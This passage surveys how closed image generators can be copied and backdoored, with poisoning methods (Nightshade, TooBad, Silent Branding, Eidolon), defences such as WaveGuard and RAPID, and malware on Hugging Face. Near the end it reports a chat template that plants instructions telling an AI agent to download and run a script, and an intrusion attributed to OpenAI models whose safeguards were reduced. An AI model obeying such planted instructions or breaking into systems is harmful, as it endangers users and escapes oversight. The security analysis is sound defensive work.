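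A second experiment used a weaker teacher, with an FID of 3.53. The new student matched its teacher more closely than the first student had, with an FID of 2.80 against the teacher, but did worse against real photographs, at 9.39. An attacker who wants people to download the copy would probably prefer the first student, because it did better against real photographs despite being a less faithful copy.

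### How pictures become training data

The prompts that the attacker sends and the pictures that come back form a training set:

$$D = \{(p_1, x_1), \dots, (p_n, x_n)\}$$

The student usually starts as an open model that can already draw most things. The attacker fine-tunes it on these pairs with the ordinary denoising loss, using the service's pictures instead of photographs. Training adds its own random noise to each picture, independent of the hidden $\varepsilon_i$ from which the service made it.

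According to *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can use such pairs to imitate a service's prompt following, visual style, handling of subjects, range of output and any specialised skills. But the pictures reveal these things only for the kinds of prompt the attacker tried.

A closed service returns only finished pictures, without the model's weights, its training data or the noise predictions it made while generating them. The lack of noise predictions makes the model harder to copy. In the BadT2I and PoisonLoRA attacks, one model learns to match another's noise predictions, so each training example shows exactly what the other model would do with a given noisy image.

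Starting from an open model also makes it hard to tell how much the attacker has copied. The student could already generate a dog on a red sofa before it was trained on any of the service's pictures, so a good picture of one afterwards is little evidence of copying. A fair test compares the student before and after training.

### Early copies of image translators

*Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first extraction attack on image translation models, which take a picture and return a changed version of it. The models it attacked were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that learns to make images that a second network, trained to spot fakes, classifies as real.

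The attacker copied three models, knowing what each was for but not its architecture or training data. The first turned landscape photographs into Monet paintings, and the attacker sent it 14,034 landscapes. The second turned selfies into anime characters and received 162,770 portraits. The third enlarged small pictures and received 2,650 of them.

The original developers of the two style models had to train on unmatched collections of photographs and paintings, because there are no Monet paintings of modern holiday photographs. The attacker had an advantage over them, since it could query the finished models to get exact before-and-after pairs, which are easier to learn from.

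On new landscapes, the original's pictures had an FID of 49.6 against real Monet paintings, and the copy's had 54.0. The anime copy did worse, with 69.4 compared with the original's 56.1 on new portraits, and 108.7 compared with 69.0 on the original's test set. But when 125 people rated the pictures from 1 to 5, they gave the anime copy (3.08) almost the same rating as its original (3.11). The gap was larger for Monet, with 2.91 for the copy and 3.20 for the original, so FID was a poor guide to which copy would satisfy people.

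Szyller and colleagues aimed for functional imitation, meaning comparable performance rather than an exact replica. Some of the anime faces from the two models had different features but were about equally convincing.

Copying a text-to-image model is probably harder than copying an image translation model. A translation model takes most of its output's content from the input photograph, so the copy has to learn only one kind of change. A copy of a text-to-image model has to learn to generate whole scenes for anything users might request.

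### Copying one artist's style

The best recent evidence that copying works comes from a defence paper, *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, May 2026). It presents WaveGuard, a method that alters pictures to make them less useful for training. To test it, Gao, Huang and colleagues first trained student models on unaltered pictures, and those results show how well copying works without the defence.

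Their teachers were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each fine-tuned on four to six works by one of 28 artists. The attacker collected pictures in that artist's style and trained a student on them. The researchers compared styles using CSD, a score that is higher when two sets of pictures look more alike.

The score was 0.830 when the attacker retrained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.792 with textual inversion, which learns only a new token. A student that started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 0.845, so the attacker doesn't need to know which version the teacher came from. In a test with only ten pictures per artist, the score was 0.844.

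The score of 0.830 is hard to interpret because the main results don't include a score for the student before training. The students trained on the most heavily protected pictures scored 0.460, which gives some idea of what a poor copy would score.

This is an easy case for the attacker. The teacher had learned the style from a few paintings, and the student had to learn the same style from a few pictures, starting from the same model or a closely related one. The attack copied a customisation, not a whole generator. Such copying could still hurt a company whose product is a house style, but the result gives little evidence of whether the student could also learn, for instance, to follow long prompts as well as a better model does.

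### Copying more than a style

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a wider range, using four kinds of picture and four teachers: PixArt, SDXL, Shuttle 3 and SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from SDXL. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned SSD-1B as the student, using a LoRA and 500 prompt-image pairs at a time.

The table gives the student's QAlign score before training and after training on each teacher's unprotected pictures. QAlign is an automatic rating of image quality, and higher is better.

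| Kind of picture | Before training | PixArt | SDXL | Shuttle 3 | SSD-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 4.63 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.02 |
| Pokémon | 4.62 | 3.68 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 2.95 |
| Celebrity faces | 4.91 | 4.18 | 4.26 | 4.57 | 3.97 |
| Landscapes | 4.51 | 4.32 | 4.21 | 4.61 | 4.17 |

The student got worse in 15 of the 16 cases. In the SSD-1B column, the teacher and the student are the same model, so the attacker started with a perfect copy. Training it on its own pictures lowered its quality every time. The loss therefore seems to come from the way the student was trained rather than from the teachers, perhaps because 500 pictures are too few.

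QAlign measures image quality, not resemblance, so the student could have become more like a teacher while its pictures got worse. The results can't show whether this happened, because they include no FID for the student before training. The choice of student also matters a good deal. In a separate test, SDXL scored 4.31 after learning from PixArt's animal faces, against 3.10 for SSD-1B.

The threat model in *RAPID* lets the attacker send unlimited queries, but 500 pictures are far fewer than a determined attacker would collect. These experiments therefore don't show whether copying a general-purpose generator works. In the work by Diao and colleagues, the student that learned from a million images ended up close to its teacher, which suggests that more images help. But the two models shared a design, and they generated images from a fixed list of object classes instead of written prompts.

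### Does copying cost more than training?

One objection to the whole idea is that extraction often costs more than building a model honestly. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, make the argument for image classifiers. Extraction saves money only if

$$n_a\,(q + c_a) < n\,(l + c)$$

On the left, the attacker sends $n_a$ queries, each costing $q$ plus $c_a$ to find the input. On the right, an honest developer gathers $n$ examples, each costing $c$ to collect and $l$ to label.

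In their example, labelling the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 would cost about $2,400. One well-known attack needs no real pictures but sends 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable pictures breaks even at 80 cents per query. Shafran and colleagues found that having data like the victim's mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. An attacker who has such data is mostly using the victim to label it, and other labellers may be cheaper.

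Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, repeat this objection but reach the opposite conclusion. They sent 100,000 public photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, choosing more from categories whose names resembled those in the classifier's task. Their copy was 94.4% accurate, compared with 95.0% for the original and 40.6% for the copy made by the attack with 20 million queries. By the formula above, an attack with 100,000 queries would be worthwhile at any price below 2.4 cents per query. The objection therefore applies to attacks that waste queries, but not to extraction in general. Zhu and colleagues leave commercial services and larger datasets to future work.

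The sum looks different for image generators. A person can label a photograph for a few cents, but commissioning a picture costs far more, so the service's answers are worth more to the attacker. On the other hand, the attacker can download a good open model for nothing and needs to pay only for what that model lacks. Here is what the pictures in these experiments would cost at a hypothetical four cents each:

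| Experiment | What the copy had to learn | Pictures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, smallest test | One artist's style | 10 | $0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues | One kind of picture | 500 | $20 |
| Szyller and colleagues, Monet | One translation | 14,034 | $561 |
| Szyller and colleagues, anime | One translation | 162,770 | $6,511 |
| Diao and colleagues | A fixed list of object classes | 1,000,000 | $40,000 |

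Query fees would hardly deter anyone from copying a style. They might deter a lone attacker, but not a company or a state, from copying a whole generator, which would probably take more than a million pictures. These figures leave out the cost of training, which for a large student model could exceed the fees.

An attacker who only wants a decent generator to put a backdoor in can use an open model. Copying a particular service is worth the effort only if the resemblance would attract users who would otherwise have ignored the backdoored copy.

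### Commercial generators and their terms

None of these studies copied a current commercial generator. Szyller and colleagues came closest, because a public website already offered the selfie-to-anime translation they studied. The site's terms restricted reverse engineering and scraping, so they rebuilt the model from the data and architecture its makers had disclosed, and attacked that version instead of querying the site.

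Such terms are common. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all prohibit customers from using outputs or services for purposes such as reverse engineering, building a competing service or training a competing model. An attacker who plans to distribute a backdoored model has much less reason to obey these rules than researchers who publish under their own names. The lack of a commercial target in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that an attack on a commercial service would fail.

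However, the results might not carry over directly to commercial services, which may rewrite prompts or refuse some of them before the model runs. The student would then learn from the behaviour of the whole service, including the rewriting, and would have no training images for the refused prompts.

People do try to copy commercial language models by querying them. Diao and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of large campaigns that used many accounts to copy a few of their valuable skills: reasoning, coding and tool use.

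### How providers can make copying harder

Contract terms can't stop anyone from saving pictures, so providers also look for suspicious accounts. According to Wang and colleagues, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request as a likely copying attempt, a weaker model answered instead. False alarms give honest customers worse answers, and an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts is harder to spot.

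Diao and colleagues designed their defence for attackers with many accounts. The provider groups prompts by topic and chooses the starting noise from the topic and the number of times that account has asked about it:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{shared}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{fresh}}$$

A single customer gets new noise with every request, so they notice nothing. But if 50 accounts each ask for a goldfish for the first time, they all get the same noise, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{shared}}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, their pictures are identical or nearly so, and 49 of the 50 add almost nothing to the attacker's collection. In theory, if $K$ accounts send $T$ queries each, the bound on the student's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large.

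With $\alpha$ at 1, the student's FID against the teacher rose from 4.53 to 26.95. At 0.7, with some prompts deliberately put in the wrong group, it rose only to 5.20, so the mild version offers hardly any protection. Although the full version is labeled "lossless", two strangers who enter the same prompt could receive the same picture, which would matter to businesses that ordered logos.

WaveGuard and RAPID instead alter the pictures. A student like those above uses an image encoder to compress each picture into a latent before learning from it. The defences make changes that people hardly notice but that shift this latent, so the student learns from a latent that doesn't match what people see.

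Older methods compute a separate change for every picture. Wang and colleagues measured about 120 seconds per picture for three of them on a professional graphics card, which is too slow for an online service. WaveGuard uses a network that Gao and colleagues trained in advance. It takes 0.025 seconds per picture, while the two slow methods in their comparison took about 18 and 20 seconds on smaller images.

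RAPID adds no serving time at all, because it retrains the service's own image decoder to produce altered pictures. This is harder than it sounds. Some older methods push each picture's latent towards a chosen target, and a single decoder can't hit a different target for every picture. RAPID's training only pushes each latent away from where it would have been. If $x$ is the normal picture, $\tilde x$ the altered one and $E_s$ an image encoder like the student's, it increases

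$$\lVert E_s(\tilde x) - E_s(x)\rVert^2$$

while keeping $\tilde x$ visibly close to $x$. It also encourages colour errors in the picture that the student's decoder rebuilds, since some shifts in the latent turned out to have little visible effect.

Both defences weakened the copies. WaveGuard lowered the style score from 0.830 to 0.640. Mist, a slow method, lowered it further, to 0.460, but changed the pictures more. With PixArt as the teacher, RAPID lowered the student's quality score from 3.10–4.32 to 1.45–1.91. However, the unprotected students were already worse than the model they started from, so RAPID's effect on a good copy is less certain.

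Attackers can also undo part of the protection by processing the pictures before training. The two columns below use different scores, but in both a higher number means a more successful attacker.

| Pictures used for training | Style match (WaveGuard) | Image quality (RAPID) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.859 | 3.10 |
| Protected | 0.613 | 1.59 |
| Protected, then cropped | not tested | 1.87 |
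| Protected, then blurred | 0.688 | not tested |
| Protected, then saved as JPEG | 0.760 | 2.59 |
| Protected, then given extra noise | not tested | 2.74 |
| Protected, then purified | 0.825 | 2.39 |

JPEG compression alone recovered about 60% of what WaveGuard had taken away and about two-thirds of what RAPID had. This is a serious weakness because people often compress pictures without intending an attack. Purification, which uses another model to clean the picture, recovered 86% against WaveGuard and about half against RAPID, although the two teams used different cleaning methods.

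Mixing in unprotected pictures helped the attacker less. With half of the training pictures protected, WaveGuard's style score was 0.664, almost the same as with all of them protected. RAPID still kept the quality score down to 2.54 when one picture in five was protected.

The provider also has to guess which image encoder the attacker's student will use. RAPID's protection transfers poorly to students whose encoder comes from a distant model family. Training the decoder against several encoders at once seemed to help, but the only evidence is example pictures. The attacker can choose a student after the provider has committed to a defence, and switch to another if the first learns badly.

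## What does a backdoored surrogate put at risk?

A backdoored copy does not change the original service, so its victims are the people who download the copy and anyone who later relies on its images.

The argument that attackers could spread backdoors this way has four premises:

1. An attacker can train a useful copy of a closed generator.
2. The attacker can add a backdoor to the copy.
3. The attacker can publish the copy under a description that people believe.
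4. People will use it.

None of these is far-fetched, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

Adding the backdoor is the easy part because the attacker holds every weight of the copy, so the methods for altering open models should all apply. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from public pretrained models and reached an attack success rate above 90% with only ten poisoned examples. There is no obvious reason why a model trained on another model's pictures would be harder to alter.

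Publishing a backdoored surrogate is easy too. According to *When LoRA Betrays*, the main model-sharing communities generally have no dedicated backdoor checks for LoRA adapters. That claim is about adapters, but a complete model has many more weights to check.

The other two premises have weaker support. Ten pictures were enough to copy one artist's style, but nobody has shown that an attacker can copy a whole commercial generator. The best evidence about users is the small trial in which harmless look-alikes of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads in a day. It shows that strangers will download an unknown publisher's file, but not that they would pick a copy of a commercial service over the many free models already available.

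No published experiment seems to have tested the whole attack, from querying a closed generator to counting the people who use a backdoored copy. PoisonLoRA's poisoned look-alikes of popular adapters come closest. But the researchers had the original adapters' weights, which an attacker on a closed service would not have, and they kept the poisoned uploads private. Properly testing whether people would use a backdoored copy would mean exposing strangers to one, so researchers may never test that step.

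### Why not simply alter an open model?

Copying a model seems unnecessary, because an attacker could download a good open model, add a backdoor in 17 seconds with EvilEdit, and publish the result the same afternoon. That attack would not depend on the least certain premise of the surrogate threat model.

Copying therefore makes sense only if it brings in enough extra users. Let $C$ be the cost of copying, $v$ what one victim is worth to the attacker, and $N$ the number of people who use each version. The attacker comes out ahead if

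$$v\,(N_{\mathrm{copy}} - N_{\mathrm{open}}) > C$$

At the hypothetical price of four cents a picture, 500 pictures cost $20 and a million cost $40,000. If each victim is worth ten cents to the attacker, the small copy has to attract more than 200 extra users to make a profit, and the large one more than 400,000, before counting training costs. Attracting 200 seems achievable, but 400,000 is a lot to expect of an unknown publisher.

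One reply to the objection is that a copy may offer something no other free model does, such as the house style of a closed service. This reply is convincing for narrow skills, which are also the ones that attackers can copy easily. It is weaker for broader skills, and it no longer applies once an open model catches up. An attacker who has copied only a style might also prefer to publish it as a LoRA adapter.

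The appeal of a famous name gives an attacker more reason to impersonate a service than to copy its model. People who would ignore one more variant of Stable Diffusion may well try a "free version" of a service they have heard of, but the attacker could offer them an altered open model under that name. Copying the service's model helps only if users would compare the pictures with the real service's and reject a poor match.

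On balance the objection seems right for general-purpose generators and wrong for a narrow skill that people want and can't get elsewhere.

### Surrogates and proxies

A surrogate and a proxy model could be the same file, but the attacker uses them differently. The attacker publishes a surrogate, whereas they keep a proxy on their own computer and use it to design a trigger or poisoned pictures for some other model.

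An attacker can improve a trigger efficiently by calculating how small changes to it would change the model's pictures. A black-box attacker can't do this calculation on the closed model, but can do it on a proxy. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that whatever works on the proxy must also work on the target. A surrogate attack doesn't depend on transfer, because the attacker alters the model that victims will run.

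TooBad, the 2026 attack that computes its own noise trigger, shows what such calculations can achieve. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers work much better than others even when the rest of the attack stays the same. A clean model that starts from noise with a pattern in it will usually draw something odd, and with a few patterns the odd result happens to lie closer to the attacker's target image $y$. TooBad searches for a pattern $\delta$ that does this well, by minimising

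$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon - M_\theta(\varepsilon+\delta,\,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(\varepsilon+\delta, t)$ is the partly denoised image that the clean model reaches at step $t$ from noise containing the trigger. The first two terms are the target image with the amount of noise for step $t$. When the partly denoised image matches this noisy target, the clean model is already heading towards the target, and the fine-tuning that follows has less to change.

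The search also keeps the pattern faint and leaves most of the noise untouched. Three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger from the model caught none of the finished attacks. When the search didn't have to keep the pattern faint, one of these detectors, PureDiffusion, caught all the attacks.

On CIFAR-10, Truong and Le compared TooBad with VillanDiffusion and *UIBDiffusion* (2024), an earlier attack with an invisible trigger. The target was a picture of a hat.

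| Training images poisoned | TooBad | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 98% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 74% |

With 0.5% of the images poisoned, TooBad's ASR was above 85% for the hat, 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. Its margin over older attacks may depend on the trigger and target, since Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% was enough for most of the combinations they tried with BadDiffusion. But on score-based models, TooBad had to poison 25% of the images to reach a 69% ASR, although the other two attacks failed completely at that rate.

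A low poison rate also matters less here than it sounds, because TooBad's attacker does the fine-tuning and can poison as many images as they like. The rate would matter a great deal to someone who could only add images to another person's dataset, but TooBad doesn't suit that attacker because it changes the forward process used in training as well as the data. TooBad mainly saves the attacker time. Computing the trigger took about five minutes, and the backdoor was then nearly complete after 3 to 5 passes over the data, compared with 30 to 50 for older attacks.

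TooBad's main method computes the trigger on a clean version of the model that the attacker then alters, so the 85% doesn't measure transfer either. The partial black-box version uses a proxy, and there is no reason to assume the same figure for it.

*UIBDiffusion* gives a hint of how much an unsuitable proxy weakens an attack. It designs its trigger with image classifiers, which do no denoising, and at a 5% poison rate it reached 16%, compared with 98% for TooBad. But its trigger was meant to be hard to see rather than quick to learn, so the choice of proxy can't explain the whole gap.

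### Attackers who can only supply training data

Transfer matters more when the attacker has no direct access to the target model. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only add captioned images to the training data and use an open model as a proxy. The attacker aims to make the trained model draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, such as cats for "dog". Everyone who types "dog" triggers the effect, so this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. Shan and colleagues proposed it as a deterrent that artists could use against companies that take their work without permission.

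The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a cat, $x^a$. They then look for a change $\delta$, too small for people to notice, that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the part of the proxy that turns a picture into the numbers the model works with. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog. A model that reads pictures the way the proxy does receives something close to a cat, with the same caption, and learns to draw cats for "dog". A model whose image encoder works differently will learn this less well.

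Poisoned images transferred fairly well among the models of 2023. When the proxy was a clean version of the target, attacks with 50 poisoned images succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and attacks with 200 succeeded more than 84% of the time. With a different model as the proxy, the success rate fell but stayed above 72% for 200 images.

Two hundred poisoned images can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions because they compete only with images of the same subject. In a dataset of 600 million images, about 0.1% had captions related to "dragon". Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images an attacker needs is proportional to the number of clean images of the subject, at about 2%.

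If that rule holds at full scale, poisoning "dragon" in the whole dataset would take about 12,500 images. The much smaller numbers above come from smaller training runs. One model was trained on a million images, and the researchers fine-tuned the others, which were already trained, on 100,000 new images. A lone attacker therefore has a better chance against a fine-tuning run than against a company training from scratch.

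*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) targets those smaller runs and uses no trigger. In its scenario, a company that wants people to see its logo blends it into objects in a collection of attractive pictures, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the collection online. When a user fine-tunes a model on the collection, the model starts adding the logo to pictures of all sorts, because the logo recurs in the training pictures and no caption accounts for it.

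When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 45% of the images that SDXL generated after training on a general collection, and in 40% after training on tarot cards. When a quarter of the pictures contained it, the figures were 10.5% and 14%. A quarter is far more than the 2% in *Nightshade*, probably because no word in the prompt triggers the logo. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the collection made it appear in 48.5% of generated images of backpacks. An attacker who wants the logo to appear in images of any subject more or less has to publish the whole collection, because adding a few pictures to someone else's would do little.

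An attack without a trigger is normally hard to hide because it affects every user. Silent branding is still hard to notice, since a logo on a backpack looks natural. It also barely changed how well images matched their prompts (the score went from 0.314 to 0.313), so ordinary quality tests wouldn't reveal it.

Jang and colleagues argue that attacks on model weights are becoming impractical because people now fine-tune open models on their own machines. This argument is only half convincing, because those people still download their starting weights from somebody, who could be the attacker. Poisoned data does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on which model the user chooses. The same method put the logo in 24% to 45% of images across Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.

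When Jang and colleagues trained new models on the poisoned model's pictures, those models also produced the logo. Someone who copies a generator by training on its pictures may therefore copy its hidden flaws too.

### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

Some developers who don't have enough photographs to train a classifier generate them instead. A surrogate might attract these developers because they need so many images. At four cents each, 20,000 images would cost $800 from a paid service, while generating them with a free local copy would cost only the electricity.

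Two studies show the harm a backdoored model could do. Neither used a copy of a closed service, but a surrogate with the same backdoor should do the same harm.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, built generators that draw everything correctly but add a faint pattern to one kind of object, such as golf balls. When a developer generates golf balls, labels them correctly and trains a classifier on them, the classifier learns to associate the pattern with the label "golf ball". The attacker can later add the pattern, which acts as the trigger, to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will tend to label it a golf ball. The generator needs no secret trigger because an ordinary request for golf balls is enough to produce the pattern.

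With generators trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) against the classifier was 99.6% for a simple pattern, slightly higher than the 96.8% for poisoning the classifier's training data directly. The ASR for other patterns ranged from 63% to 80%. When only half of the target pictures used to train the generator carried the simple pattern, the generator reproduced it less consistently, so the ASR fell to 76%, compared with 91% for direct poisoning at the matching rate.

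Few attackers would train a large generator from scratch, so the results for a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 matter more. Plain fine-tuning with a detailed pattern gave an ASR of 2.5%. Compressing a picture into a latent loses fine detail, and denoising smooths away much of what is left. Lu and colleagues raised the ASR to 46.5% by smoothing the pattern, using the same one on every picture, and changing the training loss to keep it out of other classes. The simple pattern reached 63.7%.

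These two figures are somewhat generous. In the fine-tuning tests, Lu and colleagues showed the classifier a stronger pattern than the one the generator had learned. It was a quarter stronger for the simple pattern and two and a half times as strong for the detailed one.

The developer would have little reason to complain about accuracy, because classifiers trained with the tampered pictures were about 85% accurate on clean images, compared with 82.4% for a classifier trained without generated pictures. A clean generator would have raised accuracy to 86.5%, but the developer has no way of knowing that.

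*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes the other attack, Eidolon, which causes the developer to mislabel training images. Suppose the developer asks for a cat and the prompt happens to contain the trigger. The generator draws a dog with a visual pattern on it. The developer labels the image "cat" because that was the request, and the classifier learns to output "cat" for images with the pattern. The attacker has not touched the developer's data, labels or code.

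The pattern also has to fool automatic label checks, because a dog in a folder of cats should otherwise be easy to catch. A separate image-recognition model accepted 97% of the triggered pictures as showing the requested object, compared with 0.5% when the pattern was an ordinary one. A person looking through the folder would still see that the pictures show dogs.

The attack worked on twelve classifier designs across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 50% when the trigger appeared in 0.5% of prompts, 84% at 1%, 94% at 2% and 99.7% at 5%. On the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3, Al Nahian and colleagues measured a 91% success rate for a single pair of classes, and some images were visibly grainy.

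Cleaning each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also cut accuracy on normal pictures from 85.6% to 52.6%, a loss few developers would accept.

It is much less clear whether the trigger would turn up in 1% or 2% of prompts. The attacker is no longer involved by then, so the developer has to type it by accident. One proposal is to use likely misspellings of the object's name as triggers, on the grounds that people make 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. But that rate covers every possible mistake in every word, and only particular mistakes in one word would trigger the backdoor. Also, someone who wants thousands of pictures of cats will probably write the prompt once and reuse it, so a given misspelling would appear in all of the cat prompts or in none.

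The alternative is to use ordinary words that are common in captions about the target object and rare elsewhere. This worked just as well in tests on seven classifiers, with an average attack success rate of 98.5%. It is also more plausible, particularly if the developer has a language model write varied captions.

Data-Chain Backdoor avoids the problem because it works however the developer words the request. That probably makes up for its lower ASR when the attacker publishes a surrogate and can't control what people type. With either attack, the attacker must still show the pattern to the finished classifier, which is easy if the classifier accepts pictures from the public and hard if it runs inside a factory.

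## How do tampered models reach users, and what would stop them?

An attacker with a backdoored model, adapter or surrogate still has to get people to download it. Attackers have already spread harmful files through model-sharing sites. The incidents below involved malicious code, not altered weights, but they are relevant to weight backdoors because a false name or a faked download count would help spread both.

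### A fake OpenAI release

In May 2026, the top trending repository on Hugging Face was a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an advisory from the security company HiddenLayer, an account called Open-OSS had copied the original description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to start the model by running a script.

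The script ran decoy code, then fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without any message. The harm came from the script, and the advisory contains no evidence that the model's weights were harmful.

The repository recorded 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads, nearly four a second, in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that seemed automatically generated. One pattern was a first name, a surname and three digits.

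The download count doesn't show how many people were harmed. A program can download the same file thousands of times, and a person who downloads it may never run the script or may use a Mac. The number of infected computers could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

Even so, the fake count probably helped push the repository up the trending list, where real people would see it. An attacker with a poisoned adapter could inflate its download count in the same way.

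### Look-alike names

The fake Privacy Filter used the same name as the real one under a different account name. *Typosquatting*, which means publishing something harmful under a name that people will mistake for a trusted one, is an old problem in ordinary software. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, could not cite a case on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer has since documented one, and also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script and names such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro".

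Look-alike models are harder to spot than look-alike software packages. In software, a small change to a well-known package name is a warning sign. But *I see models being a whole other thing* found that such changes are normal in model names, because people add a size, version or file format to the original name. A detector that flags every near match will therefore flag many legitimate models.

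The numbers on Hugging Face fit this. Among about a million models there in 2025, 1,574 had names suspiciously close to those of the 100 most downloaded, but only about a tenth of these had other suspicious or harmful features. Of about 127,000 organisation names, 302 were possible imitations, and roughly 5% of those were clearly malicious.

Look-alike names would work well for poisoned adapters, since image adapters also come in many versions and merges. They would work for surrogates of unreleased models too, because users have no official repository to compare the fake with. However, the lack of one should make users suspicious.

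### Abandoned names

An attacker can sometimes take over a model name that people already use. On Hugging Face, programs identify a model by its author and title, in the form "author/model". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deleted their account, anyone could register the author's name and upload a different model at the old address.

How noticeable this is depends on whether the author transferred the model to another account before leaving. If the author only deleted the account, programs that use the model visibly fail until somebody recreates it. If the author transferred the model first, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, with no interruption that would give users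 a reason to check.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security research group Unit 42, tested this on two large cloud services. They registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their catalogues, and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the computing environments where the models ran. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

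These demonstrations used malicious code, but the technique would deliver altered weights just as well. It lets an attacker replace a file after a user has chosen it, without breaking into an account. However, the attacker can only take abandoned names, so the technique mostly can't be used against the most popular models, whose authors are still active.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. This protects people who deploy through Vertex AI, but not those whose own programs still load a model from Hugging Face by its old name.

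An attacker who broke into the platform itself would have a much wider choice of names. In July 2026, an intruder entered several of Hugging Face's internal computing clusters. Zaban and Shani (2026) write in *FaceHugger* that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had modified any public model.

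### Five malicious models among three million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the "victims" in the title are downloads.

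All five were language models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that formats each conversation as text input for the model. The attackers put their instructions in the template and left the weights unchanged.

One attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model does not read. Later the attacker changed the template so that the model would begin its answers with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked the hidden program. When the user's message contained a particular phrase, another attacker's template inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

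That last case resembles a backdoor because it has a trigger and a hidden response, but the trigger is in readable text that an inspector can find and delete. Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. This method can't remove a learned backdoor, because no separate piece of text contains it.

Other counts are far higher. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%). The gap is probably mostly because Protect AI and Düzgün counted different things. A suspicious issue may only mean that a file could run code, while Düzgün counted models containing a particular kind of actual attack. Neither figure estimates how many models have altered weights.

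None of the incidents described here involved a diffusion model or an image adapter with a learned backdoor. This is only weak evidence that nobody has released one, because the investigators were looking for malicious code. Their scans would not have detected a poisoned adapter that draws a logo when somebody types "sportswear".

### What Hugging Face and Civitai check

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, each time someone changes a repository. If the scanner flags a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning. Cisco provides an updated version of the scanner for all public files.

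ClamAV doesn't catch attacks that use pickle files, which can run commands as they load. Hugging Face has a separate check for these attacks, described in its *Pickle Scanning*. The check lists the outside functions that each pickle file would call, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones, such as functions that execute arbitrary commands. A file of weights has no good reason to call those. Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

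Hugging Face also uses commercial scanners. Its *Third-party scanner* describes one from Protect AI that looks for exploits in pickle and other formats, and the site has added one from JFrog, another security company.

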